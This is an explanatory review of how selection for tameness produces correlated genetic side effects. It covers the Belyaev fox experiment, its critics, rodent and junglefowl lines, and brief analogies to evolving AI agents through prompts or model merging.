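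Breeders can use this difference to tell the two causes apart by letting a population mate at random and checking whether the correlation fades. A correlation that persists suggests pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage, which the test cannot distinguish. *Artificial selection on anther exsertion in wild radish, Raphanus raphanistrum* names those two as the possible causes of a genetic correlation of 0.85 between the lengths of the stamen filament and the tube formed by the petals. In chickens, the cause was linkage. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) report in *The neural crest cell hypothesis* that several domestication traits mapped to the same places on the chromosomes in an early cross between wild and domestic birds. After more generations of recombination, those places separated into distinct, linked genes.

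Recombination can weaken a correlation between traits, but it can also build combinations that selection then favours. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, selected the largest and smallest clones of a water flea from four lakes. Reproductive output and adult growth responded more strongly in the two lakes where the fleas reproduced sexually more often. If chance linkage had tied these traits to size, the correlations should have been weaker there. Dudycha and colleagues conclude that selection for well-matched traits was the main source of the correlations, although two lakes of each kind is a small sample.

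When each agent is copied from a single parent, there is no recombination, so its inherited traits stay linked until a mutation changes them. Pilgrim and colleagues traced lineages in the arithmetic market and found that in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founding prompt. Any quirk of that founder could have spread along with its brevity. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats training a model on one parent's output as asexual reproduction, and merging the weights of several models as the counterpart of recombination. But merging usually means averaging the weights, which dilutes what each parent learned. If one parent's training made it both docile and timid, averaging would probably weaken both tendencies without separating them.

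### Estimating the correlations

Nobody can observe a breeding value directly, so breeders infer genetic correlations by comparing relatives. For a single trait, the slope of a line predicting offspring from one parent is half the heritability, because each parent contributes half the genes. The same method works across traits. In the docility example, offspring exploration should fall by 0.075 points for each extra point of one parent's docility. Doubling that slope and multiplying by the variance of docility gives the covariance in G, 2 × (−0.075) × 100 = −15. Dividing this by the product of the genetic standard deviations, 6 × 5, gives the genetic correlation of −0.5. Walsh averages this estimate with one from the reverse comparison, which uses parental exploration and offspring docility. Breeders can also use half-siblings, because the covariance between one animal's docility and its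 half-sibling's exploration is a quarter of the genetic covariance.

A breeder can measure the responses directly with a pilot round of selection. Dudycha and colleagues kept roughly the largest and smallest 10% of their water-flea clones and measured size again in later offspring. Dividing the response (R) by the selection differential (S) gave heritabilities between 0.30 and 0.85, depending on the lake and the direction of selection. A breeder can also estimate a genetic correlation this way, by selecting one line for docility and another for exploration. In the example, docility rises by 5.04 and exploration falls by 2.1 in the first line, while exploration rises by 3.5 and docility falls by 2.1 in the second. The product of the two ratios of correlated to direct response, (−2.1/5.04) × (−2.1/3.5), is 0.25. The estimated genetic correlation is the square root of this product, with the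 sign of the correlated responses, which gives −0.5.

Results from one generation of selection can be misleading, however, if mothers influence their young other than through genes. Walsh shows this for litter size in mice, where heritability is 0.11 and a mother's own litter size has a small negative effect on her daughters' litter size. Selection for larger litters initially makes litters smaller, and the genetic gain appears only later. Breeders selecting for tameness could face a similar problem if calm mothers raise their young differently.

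### Agents that inherit weights or prompts

Parent-offspring regression needs only scores and a pedigree, so it also works for artificial agents. In *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated robots for speed, in populations of 100 over 50 generations. They compared two genetic codes, one that listed a robot's parts directly and one that held rules for growing the body. In the first generation, the heritability of speed was 0.74 with the direct code and 0.35 with the growth rules, and speed at first rose faster with the direct code. Number of limbs, which nobody selected for, was also more heritable with the direct code (0.83 against 0.67) and changed faster. This fits the theory, but De Carlo and colleagues checked only which code gave faster change, not whether predicted gains matched measured ones.

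The method changes slightly for agents copied from one parent. A copy receives the parent's whole set of instructions or weights, including effects that depend on particular combinations, so the relevant measure is broad-sense heritability, H², which includes all inherited variation. The breeder's equation becomes R = H²S, and the parent-offspring slope is not doubled. A developer could score each parent and child on docility and other traits over many tasks, then regress the child's exploration on the parent's docility. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded the descent of their 1,751 prompts, so a similar regression could be run on their data for token use and accuracy, which correlate at 0.82 across agents.

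Two complications are specific to such agents. First, a prompt-rewriting program can introduce bias. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) presents the breeder's equation within a more general formula that separates change due to selection from change during transmission, and a rewriting bias is a change during transmission. If every rewrite adds ten words, all the children are ten words longer than the slope alone would predict, but the slope stays the same. Second, parents and children may share training data. In Gilestro's language-model experiment, each child started from its parent's trained weights and then learned a new skill. If parents and children train on the same examples, they will resemble one another for that reason too, and the regression will overstate what the child inherited. Assigning the later training data at random would remove that part of the resemblance.

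### Where predictions fail

Genetic correlations are hard to measure precisely. The shrimp correlation of −0.63 has a standard error of 0.13. With the same error, the −0.5 in the docility example could plausibly be anywhere from −0.75 to −0.25, and the predicted fall in exploration could be anywhere from about 1 to 3 points a generation. In wild populations, even the direction of change can be uncertain. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* estimates a genetic correlation of −0.16 between birth date and birth weight in red deer, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.05. The predicted shift in birth date over the study was 1.41 days earlier, with an interval from 2.70 days earlier to 0.11 days later. Estimation gets harder as traits are added, because each pair of traits has its own covariance, and 16 traits have 120 pairs. *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional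 Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (2026) still describes reliable estimation of G as a fundamental statistical challenge.

In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested Gβ on 16 traits of *Brassica rapa*, a fast-growing mustard relative. They estimated G from control plants and compared the predicted changes with those seen over three generations of selection for tall or short plants. Height changed in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. Most of the 12 scent compounds also changed in the predicted direction, though about half of those predictions were indistinguishable from zero. Flower size was predicted to increase in the tall line and decrease in the short one, but it hardly changed in the tall line and increased in the short one. Zu and colleagues suggest that limited resources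 and self-fertilisation, which the equation leaves out, should also be considered.

G can change quickly. In the same experiment, the genetic variance of height was about 23 cm² in the control and short lines, but only 2.8 cm² in the tall line. In the breeding simulations of *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses*, selection also moved the genetic correlation towards zero in every setting, fastest when linkage was loose and slowest under pleiotropy. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, considers the starting variances usually good enough for a few generations, but almost useless once selection has substantially changed the frequencies of the gene variants. Breeders therefore need to estimate G again as the line changes, which becomes harder as variation runs out. In De Carlo and colleagues' growth-rule robots, heritability estimates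 became erratic once the robots were nearly identical.

A correlation measured in one environment may not hold in another. *Untangling the positive genetic correlation between rainbow trout growth and survival* lists changes of environment among the things that can reverse a correlation's sign. Breeders therefore treat a trait measured in two environments as two traits. Docility in a cage and docility in an open field would each have a row in G. Selection for docility in the cage would increase docility in the field only to the extent that the two are genetically correlated.

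The formulas also assume straight-line relationships. Parent-offspring regression gives a straight line if inherited and environmental effects both follow bell curves, but *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) points out that selected parents do not follow a bell curve. If the true relationship flattens among the most docile animals, a slope estimated from the whole population will predict too much change. Every formula here also predicts an average, and drift will move any single small line away from it.

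Finally, Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) stress that the equation covers only measured traits. It gives no forecast for a trait without a row in G, and leaving that trait out can also make the forecasts for other traits wrong if it affects which animals breed. Suppose mice with dull hearing pass a docility test more often, and the genes for dull hearing also slow growth. A breeder who measured only docility and growth would set the gradient for growth to zero and attribute the whole effect of hearing to docility. Stinchcombe and colleagues describe an alternative that estimates the genetic covariance between each measured trait and reproductive success. This method would predict the slower growth, but could not show whether selection had acted on growth itself or on something correlated with it.

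## Running selected lines with controls: the Russian fox experiment

Predictions of side effects can be wrong in size and even in direction, so breeders also run a selected line beside a control line and compare them. The best-known case is the fox experiment that Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut began in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia, which still breeds the foxes. The experiment leaves little doubt that selection made the foxes tamer, but it is weaker evidence about other traits because the founders came from an unusual population and there was only one line of each kind.

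### How Belyaev and Trut bred the foxes

Belyaev wanted to explain why domestic species share traits such as floppy ears and mottled coats although people bred them for purposes as different as transport and food. According to Dugatkin's *The silver fox domestication experiment* (2018), Belyaev supposed that people had always needed animals that were friendly towards them, and that the genes for friendliness were somehow linked to the other traits. If so, selecting for tameness alone should also produce the other traits.

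The founders were 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. The experimenters put a gloved hand into each cage and recorded how much fear and aggression the fox showed. Most foxes reacted with fear, aggression or both, though a few explored the glove, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Trut later described a longer test for pups, in which an experimenter offers the pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, first in a cage and then in an enclosure where the pup can choose between the person and other pups. The experimenter repeats this every month from the age of one month until the pup is six or seven months old, then scores its tameness.

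Dugatkin writes that the tamest 10% became parents, chosen by score alone. Kistner and colleagues, in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, put the shares at about 5% of males and 20% of females. The selection intensity is almost the same in both accounts, averaging 1.73 across the sexes on Kistner and colleagues' figures and 1.75 on Dugatkin's. The imbalance between the sexes in Kistner and colleagues' figures matters more for drift, because a few males would supply half the genes of the next generation.

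The experimenters bred a second line from the most aggressive foxes and kept a third without selecting for behaviour. *Fear and Foxes* (Simpson, 2020) reports that the tame and aggressive lines are now more than 50 generations old. Breeders kept inbreeding low and periodically crossed the tame line with foxes from other Siberian farms. Such crosses limit drift but also add founders. Unless the unselected line receives similar newcomers, the tame and unselected lines will come to differ in ancestry as well as in selection.

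### Changes in behaviour

Within six generations, some foxes in the tame line licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. Only a small minority behaved this way at first, but Dugatkin reports that the vast majority now do.

To check whether the difference was inherited, the experimenters moved newborn kits from tame mothers into the litters of aggressive mothers, and vice versa. The kits grew up to behave like their genetic parents, not their foster mothers. This rules out maternal care as the main cause, but not conditions in the womb, where a calm mother's kits may be exposed to less stress hormone.

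Belyaev's choice of founders may explain why the foxes changed so quickly. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that he selected on standing variation, the inherited differences already in the population, so the change did not depend on new mutations. They compare the experiment to breeding a working line of dogs from animals that already do the job well. In one dog study, nervousness changed within three generations when the founders were already nervous. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters that were not used to people, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

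### Stress hormones and the breeding season

By the fifteenth generation, the tame foxes' levels of glucocorticoids (stress hormones from the adrenal glands) were about half those of "wild" foxes. Over the generations, the tame foxes' adrenal glands shrank and their levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, rose. "Wild" in Dugatkin's account probably refers to the unselected farm foxes, since Belyaev called them "wild controls". That label helped spread the mistaken belief that the experiment began with wild animals.

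Tame foxes also have less ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the release of glucocorticoids, than aggressive foxes do. Simpson describes a search for the cause among the 18,940 genes active in the pituitary gland. The activity of 346 genes differed between the two lines, but the gene for the protein from which the body makes ACTH was not one of them. The researchers therefore looked at genes that might control the hormone's release. Other studies found that more than a hundred genes in the prefrontal cortex differed in activity between the two lines. But comparing only these lines cannot show which of them changed. The difference in ACTH, for example, could mean that tame foxes have unusually little, that aggressive foxes have unusually much, or both. Finding out which requires a comparison with the unselected line.

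The breeding season grew longer in 16% of the tame foxes. This did not increase reproduction, because no female raised two litters in a year and no pups survived from matings outside the normal season. Lord and colleagues suggest that the longer season may follow directly from reduced fear, since chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity and the unselected foxes had higher stress hormone levels. An early report from the experiment supports this idea. Less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. A fox's genes do not change as it ages, so the second finding suggests that fear itself delays breeding.

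If tame foxes have a longer breeding season because they are less afraid, the longer season is a side effect of selection, but not evidence that tameness genes have separate effects elsewhere in the body. It would also be easy to reverse, since a tame fox kept in frightening conditions should return to the normal season. Any white patches on its coat will remain however it is treated.

### Reading human gestures

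Hare and colleagues reported in 2005 that the tame foxes could follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do, while foxes not bred for tameness could not. Their paper's title calls this social skill a "correlated by-product" of the selection. The experimenters never tested for it when choosing parents, so it is an unselected change in the strict sense.

It is less clear that the foxes became better at understanding people. An animal must stay calm and pay attention to a person to use that person's gaze, so a frightened fox may fail for reasons unrelated to social understanding. A stronger test would compare tame and unselected foxes that are equally relaxed around the tester, or give both groups a similar puzzle that involves no human. If the tame foxes outperformed equally calm unselected foxes, but only when they had to read a person's behaviour, reduced fear would be a poor explanation.

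### Brains and skulls

Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021) describes a study in which Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of foxes from all three lines. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had larger brains than the unselected foxes and more grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies. Many of the same regions were larger in both lines, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is involved in fear. By contrast, most studies of other domestic animals had found smaller brains than in their wild relatives.

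Without the aggressive line, these results would have looked like an effect of tameness. But if larger brains shared inherited causes with tameness, selection for aggression should have made brains smaller. Hecht and colleagues suggest instead that fast evolution of behaviour may begin with an increase in grey matter, whichever direction the behaviour changes. It is also possible that drift gave the unselected line smaller brains, which would make both selected lines look enlarged by comparison. With only one control line, researchers could not tell whether this had happened.

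Skull measurements don't show the same enlargement. Kistner and colleagues filled skulls with plastic beads to measure the space for the brain, and corrected for skull size. Tame and unselected foxes differed by 0.2%, with a 95% interval from −2.2% to 2.6%, so a small enlargement remains possible. Wild foxes from eastern Canada and Maine had about 7% more space than either farm line. The farm foxes' braincases therefore shrank mostly before 1959, or shrank in both lines.

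The claim that tame foxes have shorter, wider faces rests on one earlier study by Trut and colleagues. They found that tame males had cheekbones 1.3 mm (about 2%) further apart, and that tame foxes of both sexes had braincases about half a millimetre narrower and lower. They did not correct for skull size. Kistner and colleagues did, and found no significant difference between the two farm lines in any of six linear measurements. A three-dimensional comparison of 29 points on the skull did detect a difference in shape (p = 0.028), but it was small compared with the difference between farm and wild foxes. The sample of 73 skulls included 30 from tame foxes and 23 from unselected ones, so the study could have missed other small changes.

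### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

The foxes that founded Belyaev's experiment came from lines long kept in captivity. The first successful fox farmers, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton, worked on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada in the late 1800s. They started with two breeding pairs and kept their foxes in large enclosures with hollow logs. Dalton bred for pure black fur and Oulton for white-barred hairs. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding a calm farm fox, and another shows a Canadian fox with white patches and one floppy ear.

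Lord and colleagues conclude from this history that most of the traits that made the experiment famous already existed in the ancestral population. Breeders on Prince Edward Island had deliberately selected for white patches and other unusual coats. They also noticed that mating two white-marked foxes sometimes produced offspring that held their heads askew. Belyaev later saw the same defect in his own foxes, which suggests that both populations carried the same genes. Lord and colleagues also conclude that the foxes had passed through at least three founder events, at the start of the island farms, at the export to Russia and at the start of the experiment.

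Later genetic work confirms the ancestry but suggests the founder events were less severe. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) analysed mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, in 369 foxes from ten farm populations. Every variant was North American. Most fitted an eastern Canadian origin, but a few came from Alaska or elsewhere in the west, so farmers had added wild foxes from outside the original stock. The University of Illinois's *Genetic patterns of world's farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive* adds that the Novosibirsk foxes were among the most genetically diverse captive populations, probably because of careful pedigree records. But mitochondrial DNA is only a small part of the genome, so its diversity does not show how far the genes for coats or tails have drifted.

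Kukekova (2012) notes that after decades in captivity, most farm foxes still reacted to people with fear and aggression until deliberate selection began. The early photographs of friendly foxes are compatible with this, because a few foxes could have been friendly even if most were not. Those few would have given Belyaev the variation he needed for selection.

### Three tests for a side effect

Lord and colleagues propose three criteria that a trait should meet before anyone attributes it to selection for tameness.

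- **Onset:** the trait must appear when selection for tameness begins, or at least start to spread quickly then.
- **Frequency:** the trait must be significantly more common in the selected population.
- **Association:** within the selected population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have the trait.

A difference between whole populations could be due to drift, so the third criterion compares foxes within the tame line. The tamer foxes should be more likely to have white patches if one gene affects both traits, but not if drift made the patches common. The test can still miss a real link because almost every fox in the line is now tame, which leaves little variation to compare. Crossing tame with unselected foxes and studying the grandchildren would restore the variation and break up chance associations between genes on different chromosomes.

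Lord and colleagues gathered published figures for the traits that the experiment is known for.

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | First reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Prince Edward Island farms |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Prince Edward Island farms |
| Ears that stay floppy past three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Prince Edward Island farms |
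| Earlier sexual maturity | One month earlier | – | The experiment itself |

The original reports gave no significance tests for these comparisons, and Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer individuals were more likely to have the traits. Floppy ears are very rare in both lines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.23% and 0.17% at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher would need about 87,000 foxes from each line.

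For white patches, by contrast, a gap of 12% against 1% would be significant with only 100 foxes from each line. That would show that the lines differ, but not that selection caused the difference. The 100 tame foxes share ancestors and the effects of any chance events in their line's history, so they count as a single case in a test of what selection does.

The tame foxes' curled tails may be part of their tame behaviour rather than a separate change in the body. Foxes let their tails hang when relaxed and raise them when excited. About a tenth of the tame foxes carried their tails curved and upright, perhaps only because they were excited to see people.

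### The dispute over the definition

Zeder (2020) replied in *Straw Foxes* that finding domestication traits in the founders cannot disprove a domestication syndrome. The founders came from farms where people had kept foxes for generations, so the traits may have been early signs of domestication. Trut and colleagues also published a reply. Gleeson and Wilson, summarising the exchange, describe such responses as defending both the syndrome and the rigour of the experiment.

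Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but thought Lord and colleagues' criteria were too narrow. Those criteria counted only traits that become more common as a direct result of selection for tameness, through linkage or pleiotropy. In Wright and colleagues' view, domestic animals share a small core of traits, whatever the genetic cause, and the criteria exclude some nearly universal ones. They agreed that there is little evidence that pleiotropy is the cause.

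Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that even the broader definition lacks support, because many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. They also noted that researchers have rarely estimated how much two populations would differ without domestication, given their genetic distance. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), they called the syndrome an attractive hypothesis that needs evidence.

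The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wright and colleagues ask whether domestic animals tend to share certain traits, and the cause does not matter for that question. Someone who wants to know what selecting for tameness will do to a population needs the narrower definition. Zeder's objection is logically sound, but it does not restore the experiment's original claim. If docile foxes had more young on the island farms, selection for tameness may have produced some of the traits there, but the farmers were also choosing foxes for their coats and kept no control group.

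### How far two lines drift apart by chance

Lord and colleagues argue that chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between the tame and unselected foxes. A standard calculation gives a rough estimate of how large those differences could be.

The speed of drift depends on the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal numbers of each sex, that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. When N(m) males and N(f) females breed,

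Ne = 4 × N(m) × N(f) / (N(m) + N(f))

For Belyaev's 30 male and 100 female founders, Ne is about 92, below the headcount of 130. If the experimenters later tested 300 male and 300 female pups a year and bred from 5% of the males and 20% of the females, the parents would be 15 males and 60 females, and Ne would be 48. An Ne of 50 is therefore a reasonable illustration, though the true value may have been higher or lower.

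After t generations, an isolated line is expected to lose a fraction F of its original genetic variation:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

With Ne = 50 and t = 20, F = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18. As each line loses variation, the lines also move apart. Let V_A be the variance of breeding values in the founders. For a trait influenced by many genes whose effects add up, the averages of separate lines have a variance of 2F × V_A. The difference between two independent lines has twice that variance, 4F × V_A. Its standard deviation is therefore

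2 × √F × √V_A = 2 × √0.18 × √V_A ≈ 0.85 × √V_A

Two unselected lines would thus typically differ by 0.85 additive genetic standard deviations, and about a third of such pairs would differ by more. The table gives the result for other population sizes and for 50 generations, roughly the present age of the fox lines.

| Effective population size of each line | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
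|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

In the docility example from the previous section, breeding values for exploration had a standard deviation of 5 points, so two lines with Ne = 50 would typically differ by 4.3 points after 20 generations of drift. With a genetic correlation of −0.5, selection for docility lowers exploration by 2.1 points a generation, and within a few generations the fall is too large to mistake for drift. With a correlation of −0.05, exploration falls by only 0.21 points a generation, or 4.2 points in 20 generations, which would be indistinguishable from drift in a single pair of lines.

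The same reasoning applies to white patches, if one simplifies their genetics. Suppose a fox needs two copies of one gene variant to have them. The variant's frequency is then about 0.35 in a line where 12% of foxes have patches and 0.10 in a line where 1% do, a difference of 0.25. If the founders had a frequency of 0.2 and F is 0.18, the difference between two drifting lines has a standard deviation of √(2F × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.24. The observed gap would be about one standard deviation, which chance could easily produce. Real inheritance is more complicated, since the white star on the forehead does not follow simple Mendelian rules, according to *Human Social Evolution*.

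This doesn't prove that drift caused the patches. Outcrosses to other farms should have slowed drift in the tame line, and selection may also have contributed. But an experiment with only one tame line and one unselected line cannot separate the effects of drift from those of selection, however many foxes it contains.

### Designing a better experiment

Replicate lines are the main remedy for drift. With four selected lines and four controls, each with Ne = 50, the typical chance difference between the two group averages after 20 generations falls from 0.85 to 0.43 genetic standard deviations. The spread among the controls also measures drift directly, without relying on an assumed Ne. Replication need not take more cages, since one selected line and one control with Ne = 200 each have a chance difference of 0.44, almost the same as four pairs of lines with Ne = 50. However, dividing the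 population increases inbreeding in each line, which can reduce fertility and growth.

Replicates also allow a simple check that needs no genetic model. If each of five selected lines has its own control, and the trait is equally likely to move either way, the chance that it moves in the predicted direction in all five is 1 in 32. Matsumoto and colleagues used replicates in their mouse experiment, but with only two selected lines and two controls, chance would produce agreement in the predicted direction a quarter of the time.

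Breeders should choose the control lines' parents at random, in the same numbers and sex ratio as in the selected lines. Ignoring behaviour is not enough, because breeders may still select for other traits. If they prefer evenly coloured parents because the fur sells better, they will keep white patches rare in the control line, and the tame line will appear to have gained them. Any animals brought in from outside should be distributed among all the lines. The same logic applies to software agents, and Pilgrim and colleagues used random removal and copying in their arithmetic market.

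Selecting in both directions helps identify correlated responses. A trait that shares inherited causes with tameness should generally move one way in tame lines and the other way in aggressive ones. Comparing tame lines with aggressive ones, rather than with controls, also roughly doubles the expected difference without increasing the difference due to drift. A trait that moves the same way in both, as brain size did in the foxes, needs another explanation, such as inbreeding or a change in the controls. It would therefore be useful to know how common white patches are in the aggressive foxes. If they were as common as in the tame line, tameness would be an unlikely cause.

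All lines need the same cages, food and handling, which is why *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* studied farm foxes instead of dogs and wolves. Even on one farm, if each line has its own building, a draught or an infection in one of them can look like a genetic effect, so breeders should mix the lines within each building. Keepers may also spend more time with friendly animals, so experimenters should fix the amount of contact in advance.

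Blind scoring prevents expectations from influencing both the measurements and the breeding. Belyaev was looking for the traits on Darwin's list, and Lord and colleagues note that the people scoring tameness could see those traits. An experimenter who expects a floppy-eared fox to be tame may score it a little higher, which would make it more likely to be bred. Floppy ears would then spread through unintended selection. Scorers cannot easily overlook a fox's ears, but a sensor could time how long the fox stays near the hand. Other people could judge coats and ears from photographs, without knowing the fox's line or tameness score.

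Finally, before looking at the results, the experimenters should write down which traits they will compare and how they will measure them. Lists of the traits in the domestication syndrome vary so much that almost any change could count as a success. Lord and colleagues compared ten lists and found no trait that appeared in all of them. Coat colour, the most common, appeared in eight.

Recent work on the foxes' limbs illustrates the problem. The American Association for Anatomy's *A Story Written Below the Skull* (2026) describes how Foster and colleagues scanned the spongy bone in the upper ends of the humerus and femur of 30 foxes, ten from each behavioural group. Averaged over each bone end, none of their three measurements differed between the groups. When they compared the bones region by region, they found two differences in the femur. The "wild" foxes had denser bone in one place and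 more strongly aligned bone in another than the tame foxes did. These may be real effects of selection, but a researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. The two femur measurements would be good ones to specify in advance and test in a new sample of foxes.

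## Measuring unselected changes in rats, fowl, mice and cattle

If selecting for tameness causes another trait to change, that trait should also change when breeders select other species for tameness. A trait can change by chance in one experiment, but it is unlikely to change in the same direction by chance in several. Researchers have bred rats, red junglefowl (the wild ancestors of chickens) and mice for low fear or low aggression. Few of the traits that changed in one species changed in the same direction in the others.

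### The selected lines

Belyaev's institute began breeding rats in 1972. Heyne, Lautenschläger and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Influences on Brain Gene Expression in Rats Selected for Tameness*, describe two lines from one wild-caught population. In each generation the experimenters tested how the rats reacted to a human hand. They bred from the tamest 30% in one line and the most aggressive 30% in the other, and avoided mating close relatives. In 2005 researchers took rats from both lines to Leipzig, where they kept and handled both lines identically.

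The junglefowl experiment, at Linköping University in Sweden, included an unselected line from the start. *Domestication and tameness* (Bélteky, Agnvall and colleagues, 2016) reports that each line had about 50 birds, from five to ten families a generation. A person approached each bird in stages over three minutes while an observer scored its fear.

Researchers at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands selected mice for a different kind of aggression. They put an intruder into a male's cage and timed how long the male took to attack it, then bred one line for quick attacks and another for slow ones.

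| Experiment | Founders | Test | Lines | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novosibirsk rats | About 200 rats from one wild population | Reaction to a gloved hand | Tame and aggressive | More than 90 |
| Linköping junglefowl | Birds from two zoo populations, interbred for two generations | Reaction to an approaching person at 12 weeks of age | Low fear, high fear and unselected | At least 10 |
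| Groningen mice | Wild house mice | Time until a male attacks an intruder | Quick and slow to attack | Dozens |

The rats and the junglefowl, like the foxes, had only one line of each kind, so drift could have caused many of the differences. If each rat line had an effective size of 100, the formula used for the foxes would give a typical chance difference of 1.05 additive genetic standard deviations after 64 generations. The junglefowl lines are smaller but younger. With eight pairs of parents per generation, the typical chance difference would be 0.77 standard deviations after five generations and 1.04 after ten.

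Most rat studies compare tame rats only with aggressive ones, so they cannot show which line changed. Some Novosibirsk studies add unselected rats, but these are not always a neutral control like the one in the junglefowl studies. In one test of fighting between males, the unselected rats came from stock that had bred in captivity for only seven or eight generations, so they differed from the tame rats in both selection and time in captivity.

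### Behaviour outside the test

Selecting rats for how they reacted to a hand also changed how they reacted to many other things. *Defensive reactions of “wild‐type” and “Domesticated” wild rats to approach and contact* (1994) reports that tame rats fled more slowly from an approaching person and startled less at a handclap or a touch on the back. They also squealed and boxed less when an experimenter touched their whiskers or presented an anaesthetised rat. In Leipzig, the tame rats explored more than the aggressive ones and showed fewer signs of anxiety.

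How mothers raise their pups explains little of the difference in tameness between the lines. When the Leipzig researchers swapped pups between the lines, the pups still reacted to people like the line they were born into. In a Novosibirsk fostering experiment, aggressive males raised by tame mothers became slightly more aggressive. But foster mothers did affect the pups' body weight and hormonal response to stress, so differences between the lines in those two traits may partly come from how the mothers raise their young.

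Early contact with people can also change the score. Herbeck, Amelkina and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of neonatal handling on behavior and stress-response in rats*, took newborn pups out of the nest with a gloved hand for 15 minutes a day during their first 12 days. Aggressive-line males handled this way were less aggressive towards people as adults. A fair comparison therefore requires treating the two lines equally, as in Leipzig.

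Male rats from the line bred for tameness towards people also fight less with other males, and males from the aggressive line fight more. Selection for tameness does not reduce aggression in every species, since mice bred to approach a hand defend their territory as fiercely as unselected mice. Bélteky and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the tamer junglefowl had become more dominant over other birds by the fifth generation.

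Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition*, tested whether selection had changed how chicks learn. In one test they startled eight-day-old chicks from low-fear and high-fear lines with flashes of blue light. Twenty chicks from each line saw five flashes on the first day and ten on the second, and about ten from each line saw only the second set. They report that low-fear chicks with earlier experience reacted less on the second day, while high-fear chicks reacted as if they had never seen the light. However, this does not fit their printed statistics, in which the lines differed significantly among the inexperienced chicks (p < 0.01) but not among the experienced ones, so the result needs repeating.

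In the other test, chicks found mealworms in a chamber with dots or stripes on its walls and later chose between the two patterns. The lines did not differ in their first choice or in the time they spent in the rewarded chamber. If selection changed learning at all, it probably changed how quickly chicks stop fearing something harmless, rather than how well they learn in general. But the chicks had only five half-minute visits to each chamber, so the test might have missed a modest difference.

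### Low aggression with a different way of coping

The Groningen mice show that less aggressive animals are not necessarily less stressed. Under threat, males from the quick-attack line tend to flee or to bury the object that shocked them. Males from the slow-attack line are more likely to stay still, and a forced swim raises their stress hormones more and for longer.

The lines also respond differently to change. Quick attackers form routines easily and keep to them. When an experimenter alters a familiar maze, quick attackers run it much as before, whereas slow attackers stop to investigate the alteration. Researchers describe the quick attackers' coping style as active and rigid, and the slow attackers' as passive and flexible.

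A breeder who selected only for slow attack would therefore also get animals that freeze more, release more hormone under stress and pay closer attention to their surroundings. Each of these could be useful or harmful. The extra attention brings little benefit in a stable cage but might help an animal whose food or shelter keeps moving. It is hard to compare these mice directly with the tame rats because the mouse experiment selected on territorial attacks against male intruders, while the rat experiment selected on reactions to a human hand, which are mostly self-defence.

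### Stress hormones and brain chemistry

Lower stress hormone levels are among the best-known results of the fox experiment, and the rat results at first seemed to confirm them. In Leipzig, the tame rats had smaller adrenal glands and less corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, than the aggressive rats. An earlier comparison, *Selection Vector and Ontogenetic Development of Behavior under Domestication* (1997), had concluded that selecting foxes and rats for tameness changed their hormones and brain chemistry in the same direction.

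Herbeck and colleagues report that the difference in stress response had almost disappeared by the seventieth generation, mainly because stress no longer raised corticosterone as much in the aggressive rats. Yet the tame rats were still as tame as before, and the aggressive rats as aggressive. If the same genes had fully controlled both traits, the hormone difference should have lasted as long as the difference in behaviour.

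It is not clear why the two traits stopped being correlated. Recombination may have separated linked genes, or drift may have changed genes that affect only the hormone. Heyne and colleagues found that many genes affecting tameness still varied within both lines after more than 64 generations, so a line could keep its behaviour while its genes continued to change. A side effect of selection measured at generation 40 may therefore be quite different at generation 75.

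Herbeck and colleagues also cite the NC100 and NC900 mouse lines, bred for low and high aggression. Their corticosterone levels did not differ at rest or under stress. Low aggression has thus come with a weaker stress response in the early rats, a similar one in the NC mice and a stronger one in the Groningen mice.

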